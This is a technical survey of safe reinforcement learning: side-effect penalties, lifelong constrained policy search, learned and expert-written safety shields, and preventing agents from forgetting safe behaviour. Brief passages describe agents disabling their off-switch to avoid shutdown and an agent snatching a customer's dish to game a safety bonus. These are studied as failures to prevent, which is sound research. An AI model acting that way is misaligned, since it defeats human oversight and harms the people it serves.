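$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{R}}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent at the green pattern has one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if it stays still, 9.8 if it steps around the pattern and 6 if it steps into it. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalties are 0, 0.02 and 0.4. A small task reward is enough to make stepping around worthwhile, but stepping into the pattern requires a reward 20 times as large.

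The formula also penalises gains in ability. Turner and colleagues include them because an agent facing shutdown would greatly increase its ability to achieve other goals by disabling its off-switch, and a formula that covered only losses would not penalise this.

The tests of AUP used five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. Five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. An AUP agent that had a perfect model of its world and compared outcomes nine steps ahead passed all five tests. A version without a model still disabled its off-switch, because it compared only the next step and so missed most of the delayed effect.

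In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent first explores at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder learns to compress the resulting images to one number, which serves as the auxiliary reward. The agent spends a million steps learning to collect this reward, then trains on the real task with the AUP penalty. The auxiliary reward has no obvious meaning and does not single out green cells.

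The table compares the results with ordinary PPO.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Append, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Append, more green cells | Lower | 63% of PPO's |
| Append, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |
| Prune | About equal | About 75% of PPO's |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state usually earned no reward there. Compressing the whole scene to one number may help, since that number can be unaffected by much of the random flickering.

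The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the append task with fewer green cells, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, instead of 28% as many. The main experiments also tested agents on the eight levels they had trained on, whereas some agents in the second set were given a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but AUP still caused fewer than PPO at every setting.

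### What is tied to the task and what to the environment

Within SafeLife, SARL's safe agent is largely independent of the task, since one trained on prune levels can guide an agent that is learning to append. But it is a trained network that takes SafeLife's grid as input and chooses among SafeLife's actions. The loss uses the distance between the two agents' action probabilities, which makes sense only if both have the same actions. If the warehouse robot gained a screwdriver, a safe agent without a "turn the screwdriver" action would have no probability to compare. An owner could reuse the safe agent when the robot switches from moving boxes to counting stock, but would probably have to train a new one for the workbench.

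With AUP, the formula can move to a new environment, but the learned values can't simply move with it. Turner and colleagues tuned the settings on one SafeLife task and kept them for the other three, which is some evidence that the recipe is general. On three of the tasks, they trained the autoencoder and the auxiliary values only on levels from the task at hand. For the append task with spawners, agents first practised on the append levels with fewer green cells, and the autoencoder and auxiliary values learned from both kinds of level. Some learning therefore carried over between those two tasks, but no agent had to rely on auxiliary values in a task that had played no part in training them. (Whether either method spares an agent from having to recognise hazards depends on what its networks can represent.)

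The 2019 AUP paper suggests how an agent could carry over what it learned from a series of jobs. An agent might learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the value functions from all three jobs as auxiliary goals for a fourth. It would then avoid breaking vases, making messes and interfering with the equipment. This is attractive for lifelong learning because every job would add something to protect. Turner and colleagues did not test the idea, and the SafeLife results are a reason for caution. Agents there did well with one auxiliary goal but surprisingly poorly with four or eight. Those goals were random, so goals from real jobs might work better, but learning more jobs would not automatically make an agent more careful.

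AUP also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. In such an environment, the designer has to supply another safe course of action for comparison, which requires some of the knowledge about hazards that AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

### When the task requires irreversible change

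If restraint means leaving the world as it was, it appears to rule out many useful jobs. The workbench robot, for example, can't assemble a chair without drilling holes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this objection defeats one common safeguard, a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. Once the agent breaks an egg, it can't return to that state and loses the bonus, so the bonus no longer gives it a reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

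Their alternative gives the agent partial credit through a bonus based on how quickly it could still complete many possible later tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. A task that would take $n$ steps contributes $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1, and an impossible task contributes nothing. If there are 100 possible later tasks, breaking the eggs might rule out three of them and burning down the kitchen 90, so the agent still has a strong reason to avoid the fire after it has broken the eggs.

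Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid game where the agent collects coins that disappear, so the task is irreversible. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing two boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. It trapped both boxes when it had no safeguard, and also when it had the bonus for returning to the start. It trapped neither when the future-task bonus was calculated exactly, but an average of 0.53 boxes per episode when a neural network approximated that bonus.

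The bonus creates a new problem when other people use the same world. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because an eaten dish can't be part of any later task. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by giving credit only for tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing.

That comparison can lead an agent to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state. But an AUP-style agent that opens the front door to go shopping may then leave it open, even if the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent received the penalty for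 that damage when it opened the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel it. Lindner and colleagues consider the choice of comparison an unsolved problem.

The objection therefore applies to a ban on irreversible change but not to a graded penalty. SafeLife's prune task requires the agent to destroy red cells, and AUP agents earned about as much reward on it as ordinary agents. But the penalty must be weak enough to permit the necessary damage. AUP agents in SafeLife stopped moving when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was too large. Krakovna and colleagues chose the strongest bonus that still let the agent complete its current task, so the weight in their experiments depended on the task even though the principle did not. A weight chosen for moving boxes might keep the robot from drilling at all.

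The size of a change is also a poor guide to how harmful it is. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of oxygen. The penalty doesn't distinguish poison from oxygen at any value of $\lambda$, so someone has to tell the agent which changes matter.

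Developers of language-model agents have partly returned to explicit labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol, through which a server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, although these marks are only advisory. It also describes a guard called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A label on a tool applies in every task that uses it, so it carries over more easily than a trained safe agent. But the same deletion tool might remove a temporary file or a customer database, and a guard that blocked every use of it would also block deletions the user asked for.

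## Sharing knowledge and recording mistakes over a lifetime of tasks

SQRL's walking robot and the robots in the hallway each learned in one setting and then moved to another. A warehouse robot that works for ten years will change jobs many times. Because the jobs overlap, it can find out which parts of its skill stay useful and improve them each time it uses them. It will also meet rare dangers that it would probably miss in a single move. If a forklift reverses out of a blind doorway in 1% of jobs, the robot has a 1% chance of meeting it in the next job but an 87% chance of meeting it at least once in the next 200. Ten robots that pool their experience would get through 200 jobs after 20 each.

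*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) presents a method that uses the overlap between tasks by building every task's policy from the same components. *A Rule-Based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents one that learns from accidents by adding to a list of rules that block dangerous actions.

### Policies built from shared components

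Bou Ammar and colleagues use much simpler policies than the neural networks in the other experiments. Each policy is a short list of numbers, $\alpha$, that sets how the robot responds to its measurements. For a robot rolling towards a target, the first number might set how hard it pushes for each metre still to go, and the second how hard it brakes for each unit of speed. The list for task $t$ is

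$$\alpha_t = L\,s_t .$$

The columns of $L$ are components that all tasks share, and $s_t$ contains the weights that combine them into the policy for task $t$. For example, the robot might have one component, $(2,1)$, that pushes and brakes, and another, $(0,1)$, that only brakes. If the weights for moving boxes are 2 and 1, the policy for that task is $2\cdot(2,1)+1\cdot(0,1)=(4,3)$.

Each task also has safety constraints, written $A_t\alpha_t\le b_t$, which restrict these numbers, for example by limiting the torque on a joint. Suppose the box-moving job has a single constraint that the first number must not exceed 3, because a robot that pushes harder could injure someone. The policy $(4,3)$ breaks it. With the components held fixed, the nearest permitted weights are 1.5 and 1, which give $(3,\,2.5)$. The robot now brakes less as well, because the first component supplied some of the braking.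 The constraint doesn't cover braking, so whoever writes the constraints has to foresee such effects.

The agent learns in rounds, and each round brings a batch of runs from one task, either new or familiar. After $r$ rounds, the problem to solve is

$$\min_{L,S}\ \sum_{j=1}^{r}\eta\, l_{t_j}(L s_{t_j})+\mu_1\lVert S\rVert^2+\mu_2\lVert L\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_t L s_t\le b_t\ \text{ for every task } t \text{ met so far.}$$

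Here $t_j$ is the task in round $j$, $S$ collects the weights of all tasks, and $l_t$ is the loss, which measures how badly a policy performs task $t$. (The paper calls this a cost, but it does not measure harm.) The constant $\eta$ sets the influence of each round, and the terms with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ keep the numbers small. Further limits stop the components from shrinking to nothing or growing without bound.

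In each round, the method first improves the components and weights as if there were no constraints. It then moves to the nearest solution that satisfies the constraints of every task it has met. It includes the old tasks because they use the same components. Suppose furniture work changes the first component from $(2,1)$ to $(2.4,1)$. With its old weight of 1.5, the box-moving policy would push with a strength of 3.6 and break its limit of 3, even though the robot hasn't moved a box in the meantime. To satisfy the old constraint, the method lowers the weight to 1.25, which brings the strength back to 3.

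### What the regret bound promises

*Regret* compares the agent's total loss with that of the best fixed solution, chosen in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(R)=\sum_{j=1}^{R} l_{t_j}(\theta_j)\;-\;\min_{u\in\mathcal{K}}\sum_{j=1}^{R} l_{t_j}(u).$$

The symbol $\theta_j$ stands for all the components and weights in round $j$, $R$ is the number of rounds, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of solutions that satisfy the constraints. Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that the regret of their method grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt{R}$, whatever order the tasks come in. This growth is *sublinear*, meaning slower than $R$, so the average regret per round approaches zero. For example, a regret of $10\sqrt{R}$ would average 1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.1 per round after 10,000. The regret of the earlier lifelong methods they discuss grows in proportion to $R$, so the average doesn't shrink.

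The bound concerns performance, and the constraints only determine which solutions are allowed. Low regret also doesn't guarantee good performance, because regret is measured against the best fixed solution. If two components cannot express a good policy for assembling chairs, that solution is bad at it too.

The bound in the proof is also proportional to the number of different tasks. It is still useful for a robot that rotates among ten jobs for years, but if every round brought a new job, this factor would grow as fast as $R$ and the bound would give no useful guarantee. The proof also replaces each loss with a linear approximation around the previous solution, so it applies to the real losses only as far as the approximation is accurate.

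Limits on a policy's numbers also only indirectly constrain what happens to the robot, because someone has to work out beforehand that, say, a push above 3 is dangerous. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, constrain the state itself, requiring it to stay inside a safe region with high probability while the agent is still learning how the system moves. They also achieve regret that grows roughly with the square root of time, but only for a single one-dimensional linear system. It would be much harder to get a comparable guarantee for a robot with many joints and many jobs.

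### Springs, poles and quadrotors

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested their method on simulations of a mass on a spring, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). They made ten tasks for each system by changing physical properties such as the length of the pole or the drone's inertia. The goal stayed the same, but small physical changes altered the best policy considerably. Each round had 50 runs of 150 steps, and training lasted from 150 rounds for the mass to 10,000 for the quadrotor.

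The method performed better from the start and learned faster than both PG-ELLA, an earlier lifelong learner without safety constraints, and a standard algorithm that learned each task separately. On the mass and the cart-pole, the standard algorithm did worse even though it received 50 extra runs per iteration. These comparisons are good evidence that sharing components speeds up learning, but they used tasks without constraints, so they don't show how well sharing works when each task has its own safety limits.

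In separate tests, Bou Ammar and colleagues added constraints but repeated a single task in every round. They counted how many times each method had to observe the task before its policy satisfied the constraints.

| System | Method with constraints | PG-ELLA | Standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| Pole on a cart | 1 | 309 | 320 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 510 | 545 |

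The gap is large because only the first method received the constraints. The other two entered the safe region only when their search for better performance happened to take them there. The first method obeys its constraints by construction, and the result confirms this. Even this method gives no protection at the start of a new task, because the agent observes a batch of runs before it first applies that task's constraints.

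The method therefore transfers skill, but people must still specify what is safe through the constraints they supply. If the warehouse owner gives the robot a new job and forgets to include the limit on pushing, the shared components will not restore it. The robot could then push with a strength of 4, even if it had obeyed the limit in 50 earlier jobs.

### A table of past catastrophes

An agent can also start without constraints and learn them from its own accidents. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) starts with the simplest version of this idea. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the ShieldPPO algorithm stores the exact state and action in a table and never allows that pair again. The table doesn't depend on the reward, so it applies to any task in the same environment, and one agent can copy it from another.

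The tests of ShieldPPO used a grid where an agent loses 1,000 points for stepping into lava and earns 10 for reaching the goal. In the first test, about 94% of episodes had no lava, but the rest could contain it in an enormous number of arrangements. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and learned the best policy, while every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. When ten agents shared a table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. In a test with three possible goals, the other algorithms learned to stand still, but ShieldPPO reached all three because each entry in its table was useful whichever goal the agent had.

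The grid suited this method because the agent could not see the lava, only a code for the current arrangement. Nothing it learned about one arrangement could help with another, so no method could do better than remembering exact cases. In a real warehouse, exact states almost never recur, so a record of hitting someone 2.31 metres from a door would not stop a robot from doing the same at 2.32 metres.

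### How a crash becomes a rule

The rule-based shield stores conditions instead of exact states, so one accident can protect the agent in many similar situations. The agent does not work out these conditions itself. A person does, in five steps:

1. The agent crashes, and the simulator reports the crash without identifying the action that caused it.
2. Training pauses, and an expert receives a record of the episode and a video.
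3. The expert identifies the mistake, which may have happened well before the crash. A car that enters a bend too fast has already made its mistake while it is still on the road.
4. The expert writes one or more rules, as computer code or logical expressions, that describe when such an action is dangerous.
5. The rules join the shared list, and training resumes.

Shperberg and colleagues call the expert a "Mistake Analysis Entity" because a program could in principle do the same work, but in their experiments the expert was one of the paper's authors. They require that at least one of the new rules block the mistake that caused the crash, and that no rule block a safe action. The expert's rules determine which other mistakes the shield prevents, so two experts who watch the same crash could protect the agent from different mistakes.

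Before each action, the shield masks every option that breaks a rule, as SQRL does with risky actions. If every option breaks a rule, the shield picks one at random and can no longer guarantee that the agent never repeats a mistake. SQRL's choice of the least dangerous option seems better here. The shielding method also assumes that an action that is dangerous in a given state in one task is dangerous in that state in every task. This assumption is reasonable for crashes, but it requires the state to include every circumstance that affects the danger.

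### When a rule is too broad or too narrow

The most common crash was driving into the car ahead. The expert's rule applies if both cars are in the same lane, facing the same way, with the agent behind. It forbids the agent to speed up if it would then be unable to stop in time should the car ahead brake at once. This follows a formula for the minimum safe gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model by the company Mobileye:

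$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+ .$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear driver's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_f$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

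In a hypothetical case, the agent drives at 20 metres per second and reacts in one second, and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are all 5 metres per second squared. The agent crashes after speeding up 40 metres behind a car that is also travelling at 20 metres per second. The table compares three rules an expert could write after the crash, in the original situation and three later ones.

| Speed of car ahead | Gap | Safe gap by the formula | Rule: this exact state | Rule: any gap under 45 m | Rule: the formula |
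|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (the crash) | 40 m | 45 m | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| 20 m/s | 39 m | 45 m | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 0 m | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Stationary | 60 m | 85 m | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

The exact-state rule is too narrow and misses a nearly identical danger. The 45-metre rule is too broad in the third situation, where the car ahead is pulling away, and too narrow in the fourth, where it has stopped. No other fixed distance would solve both problems, because the rule would still leave out the speed of the car ahead. Once the expert adds that speed, the rule works in all four situations.

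A rule that works in one setting may still fail in another. On a wet road that halves both cars' braking, the safe gap in the first situation grows to 67.5 metres, but a rule that doesn't account for the road surface would still let the agent speed up at 50 metres. The expert might never notice this omission in a simulator where every road is dry.

Mobileye's model also has gaps. In one episode, two other cars collided at an intersection, and the impact pushed one of them into the agent's path. The agent could have avoided that car, but the model does not account for how a collision changes a car's motion. Shperberg and colleagues argue from this that designers cannot anticipate every danger and that some mistakes have to happen before anyone can learn from them. The episode supports the first claim better than the second, since designers could have found this gap by deliberately simulating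 collisions.

### Six driving tasks and 28 rules

The experiments covered six driving tasks: following a highway, merging, letting another car merge, turning left at an intersection, using a two-way road and making a U-turn. Each episode used one of these tasks at random, with its own reward function. The agent saw the position, speed and heading of its own car and the ten nearest others, and could speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or do nothing.

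With the rule-based shield, PPO quickly reached a crash rate of almost zero and usually earned more reward than the alternatives. The expert wrote only 28 rules across all five runs, and each run needed between 24 and 26 of them. Most were added within the first 40,000 steps, and about four more per run were added later for rarer mistakes.

The alternatives failed in different ways. The table of exact states did no better than ordinary PPO because the agent almost never visited the same state twice. PPO with a large penalty for crashes sometimes did worse than PPO without one. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier usually earned little reward and still crashed often. Another constrained algorithm, CPO, matched the shield on the highway, but on the two-way road it converged to a policy that always hit oncoming traffic.

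Shperberg and colleagues also tested a learned shield, a neural network trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions. It needs no expert and led to fewer crashes than ordinary PPO in most tasks, but it did clearly worse than the written rules. It can also block safe actions or let the agent repeat an old mistake. The comparison favours the rules because an expert who knew about driving wrote them, while the network learned only from the agent's own experience.

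In a second experiment, ten agents drove at the same time. With a shared list of rules, they made almost ten times fewer mistakes in total than agents with separate lists. This is about what one would expect, since agents with separate lists each have to experience every kind of crash themselves. Sharing did not make the agents learn to drive well any sooner, because that takes much longer than collecting the rules. It would still be worthwhile for ten robots in a warehouse if it reduced injuries.

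The experiments support transfer only among these six tasks, because the expert saw crashes from all of them and Shperberg and colleagues did not test the finished list on a seventh. They expect the expert's workload to fall exponentially as new kinds of mistake become scarce, but they also assume that rare events have a long tail, so new ones will keep appearing. Both can be true in a simulator with six scenarios, but on public roads new kinds of mistake could keep an expert busy for years.

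### Revising rules that no longer fit

The shield can only add rules, so it becomes stricter over time. Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may accidentally block safe actions and consider this tolerable if it hardly affects the reward. But over a lifetime of tasks, a rule that was harmless in one job can obstruct another. A rule against moving the robot's arm towards a person would cause no trouble in the aisles, but at the workbench it would stop the robot from handing anyone a screwdriver.

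*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes the related problem that a shield can make an agent too conservative, because the agent never experiences some situations. It suggests using a shield early in training and gradually removing it as the policy becomes safe without it. That may work within one task, but exploration starts again with each new task, so the agent would need the shield again.

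Over a long series of tasks, it is better to revise the rules. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically for agents built on language models. The system starts with rules from experts and recorded sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the safe sessions that a rule wrongly flagged and the unsafe ones that the rules missed, then looks for conditions that are common in one group and rare in the other. It uses these conditions to build candidate changes, such as an added requirement or an exception, and keeps the best one. For example, it might add an exception for temporary files to a rule against destructive commands.

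On 291 recorded sessions, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for agents in physical settings. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe sessions the rules catch, and a perfect score is 1. False alarms fell by up to 94%. But the system can only build rules from a library of 16 to 24 conditions for each kind of agent. If the library has no condition for temporary files, the system cannot add that exception, even with more labelled sessions. Its designers still have to choose the features, as the driving expert did.

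*LiSA* (2026) and *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) both set how broadly a rule applies when they first write it. *LiSA* uses a language model to turn reported failures into short, reusable rules without case-specific names, and to mark each as a general policy or a local exception. The second, a memory system for household robots, writes rules about tags such as "flammable" and "heat source" instead of particular objects. A rule that keeps flammable things away from heat then applies to a curtain in one home and a tin of wood glue in another. The rule can also be reused on a different robot, because only the part that refers to the robot's actions needs rewriting. However, it protects the glue only if the robot tags the tin correctly.

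### The first encounter with a new danger

The table shows what the two main methods would each provide if the warehouse robot picked up a nail gun for the first time.

| | Safe lifelong policy search | Rule-based shield |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | Shared components and each task's weights | A driving policy, but not the rules |
| What people supply | Constraints for each task, in advance | Rules for each new kind of accident, afterwards |
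| What carries over to a new task | Skill | Rules |
| First encounter with the nail gun | Protection if the new task's constraints cover it | No protection unless an older rule happens to cover it |

Lifelong policy search requires the owner to know about the danger beforehand and express it as limits on the policy's parameters. It is hard to see how a limit on pushing or braking could express "don't fire while a hand is in front of the nozzle". A rule can express this easily, but the expert writes it only after somebody has been hurt. A robot could use both methods, with the shared components making it skilful and the rules blocking dangerous actions, though neither paper tests this.

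For some dangers, even one accident is too many. The owner could have the robot make its mistakes in a simulator, or ask the expert to write rules after near misses as well as injuries. Another option is to check an unfamiliar action before taking it. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system in which a language model proposes a rule whenever no stored rule fits the situation. A learned model of traffic predicts what would happen over the next few steps, and the system stores the rule only if the prediction passes its safety checks. These rules recommend actions, while the shield's rules block them. The paper reports nearly 50% fewer collisions and that the system needs the language model less often as its memory grows.

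This removes the need for an expert and, in some cases, for a first accident. But the traffic model was trained on recorded driving, so its predictions are probably least reliable for the rare events that no stored rule covers. Similarly, a robot that has never seen a nail gun being fired would struggle to predict where the nail will go.

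## Keeping earlier safety while learning later tasks

A lifelong agent also returns to old tasks, and it may no longer do them safely. Suppose the warehouse robot moves boxes for a year, builds chairs at the workbench for a year, and then goes back to the aisles. In the aisles, it learned to brake whenever someone was in front of it. At the workbench, a colleague stands in front of it all day, out of reach of the arm, so it has to learn to keep working when someone is there. It may then fail to brake for people when it returns to the aisles.

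Suppose the network computes only two scores when a person is ahead, 0.7 for braking and 0.4 for carrying on. The robot takes the action with the higher score. The 0.4 is a weight in the network, and training raises it to 0.75 because carrying on earns more reward at the workbench. The robot has no near misses in the aisles during that year, so nothing lowers the weight again. On its first day back, carrying on scores higher than braking, and the robot drives at the first person it meets.

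This is catastrophic forgetting of safety. Its owner would have trouble noticing it in advance, because the robot works perfectly well at the bench. (Developers who fine-tune a language model after its safety training run a similar risk.)

### A definition that covers old and new tasks

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define the problem by extending the constrained Markov decision process to a series of tasks. Each task can have its own physics, rewards, costs and cost limit. While learning task $\tau$, the agent looks for the policy that solves

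$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{(\tau)}_{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}\ \ge\ V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}-\epsilon & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,\\[2pt]
C^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}\ \le\ d^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every earlier task and for } \tau .
\end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the expected discounted reward, $C$ is the expected discounted cost and $d$ is the cost limit. The policy $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best one the agent found while training on task $\kappa$, and $\epsilon$ is the drop in reward that the designer will tolerate. The cost limits have no such tolerance. The robot may become a little slower at moving boxes, but its expected cost in the aisles must stay within the old limit.

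Coursey and colleagues treat these limits as soft constraints, which apply on average and allow individual violations. This lets them study how safety trades off against adaptation. Under a hard constraint, a single violation would be a failure, so an agent would have to retain every behaviour that safety depends on. Coursey and colleagues also assume that tasks change abruptly and that the agent knows when they change. Both assumptions make forgetting easier to study, but a real robot whose brakes wore out slowly would not be told that its task had changed.

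### Robots that lose and regain their legs

In all three test environments, the agent leaves a task or condition and later returns to it. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, trains with both legs, then without its back leg, then with both again, and so on through eight stages of a million steps each. It earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds about 3.2 metres per second. Ant, a four-legged robot, goes through the same sequence, losing two legs at a time. In the third environment, a robotic arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

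Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods. PPO ignores both safety and forgetting. Three methods from safe reinforcement learning (CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPPO-PID, which adjusts the multiplier more smoothly) try to respect the cost limit. Experience replay mixes stored data from old tasks into the training on new ones. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered earlier:

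$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\bigl(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2 .$$

The importance $F_i$ measures how strongly a small change in weight $i$ would alter the old policy's choices, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda F_i$ is 10, changing the robot's weight $i$ from 0.4 to 0.75 adds about 0.61 to the loss. Training will still make this change if it lowers the new task's loss by more than 0.61.

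The paper introduces the last two methods, *Safe EWC* and *Cost-Fisher EWC*. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged but reduces a weight's importance if it contributed to costly behaviour, so that unsafe habits are easier to overwrite.

The table shows averages over five runs. A forgetting score of 0.5 means that an agent returning to a task had lost about half of what it had gained from training on it. Costs are totals per visit to a task.

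| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| PPO with multiplier | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 56,000 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
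| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,000 |

No method did well on all three measures in both environments. Preventing forgetting does not by itself make an agent safe, as PPO with EWC illustrates. EWC preserves whatever the agent learned, and an agent that never took costs into account has not learned to avoid them. Cost-Fisher EWC did not solve this either, because making unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite achieves little while the reward still favours it.

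Safe EWC looks best for HalfCheetah, although its cost varied so much between runs that its lead over CPPO-PID may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for Ant, where Safe EWC earned the same reward as CPPO-PID, about 2,690, but its cost was 312 instead of 801, with little variation between runs. However, a speed limit is an unusually easy safety test, because a robot that has forgotten how to run is too slow to break it. This is the main reason experience replay had a low cost.

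Safe EWC succeeded on only 14% of attempts with the arm, which has to move past the mug to do anything useful. The penalty weight of 5 probably explains much of this. It deducts 5 points per step from the speeding HalfCheetah, but 450 from the arm when the mug is lying on its side. Ray and colleagues warned in 2019 that designers cannot predict how a fixed penalty will turn out, and a series of different tasks makes the problem worse. Safe EWC's low forgetting score with the arm is not much of an achievement, because it had barely learned the tasks and so had little to forget.

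Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO with EWC to the last printed digit, so this penalty probably had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number during an update, and adding a fixed number to the loss does not change how the weights are updated. Coursey and colleagues instead suggest that the penalty was too weak.

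### Forgetting the mug

The forgetting scores measure lost reward or success, so they do not show whether an agent forgot its safe behaviour. The best evidence on that comes from CPO's cost around each change of task. The cost jumped when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. That jump could simply reflect a new movement near the mug. But the cost jumped again when the button task returned, after the arm had trained on the drawer and the faucet. The agent had already learned to push the button with a mug in the way, so forgetting is the more likely explanation for the second jump.

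Safe EWC showed no such jumps, but this does not prove that it retained the safe behaviour, because an arm that seldom reaches the button also has fewer chances to knock over a mug. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should preserve safety constraints explicitly rather than rely on retaining reward performance to preserve them too.

### A certified range for every weight

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, preserve safety explicitly by replacing EWC's penalty with a boundary that no update can cross. Safe lifelong policy search also kept old constraints in force, but people had to write them as limits on the policy's numbers. SafeAdapt computes the limits itself from labels on actions, in three steps:

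1. **List the dangerous situations.** A person supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to harm on the next step. The method uses it to list every state of the old task (the *source task*) that has at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions available there.
2. **Certify a region of weights.** Starting from a policy that is already safe on the source task, the method looks for the widest possible range around each weight. Every network whose weights all lie within their ranges must choose a safe action in every listed state.
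3. **Clip each update.** The agent trains on the new task with any gradient-based algorithm. After each update, the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of the range.

Suppose the robot's weight for carrying on starts at 0.4 and has a certified range of 0.2 to 0.6. Training at the workbench would raise it to 0.75, but the method clips it to 0.6. Braking still scores 0.7, so the robot would still brake in the aisles. If a later update would set the weight to 0.5, the method applies it unchanged because it is within the range.

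A weight of 0.65 would also have been safe if nothing else in the network had changed. But the score for braking depends on other weights, which can move within their own ranges and might lower it to 0.61, so the method has to certify all the ranges together. It cannot test every combination because there are infinitely many, so it passes whole ranges through the network. For example, multiplying an input of 2 by a weight between 0.2 and 0.6 gives a result between 0.4 and 1.2, and the next layer receives that range as its input. The final layer gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each action. These bounds are always valid but become looser in deeper networks, which makes the certified region smaller than it needs to be.

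During the search, the method works with probabilities. It adds up the probability that the policy gives to the safe actions in each listed state, and requires the total to exceed

$$\frac{M}{1+M},$$

where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If a state has two safe actions, their total must exceed 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action must be safe. The test can reject a safe policy but never accepts an unsafe one.

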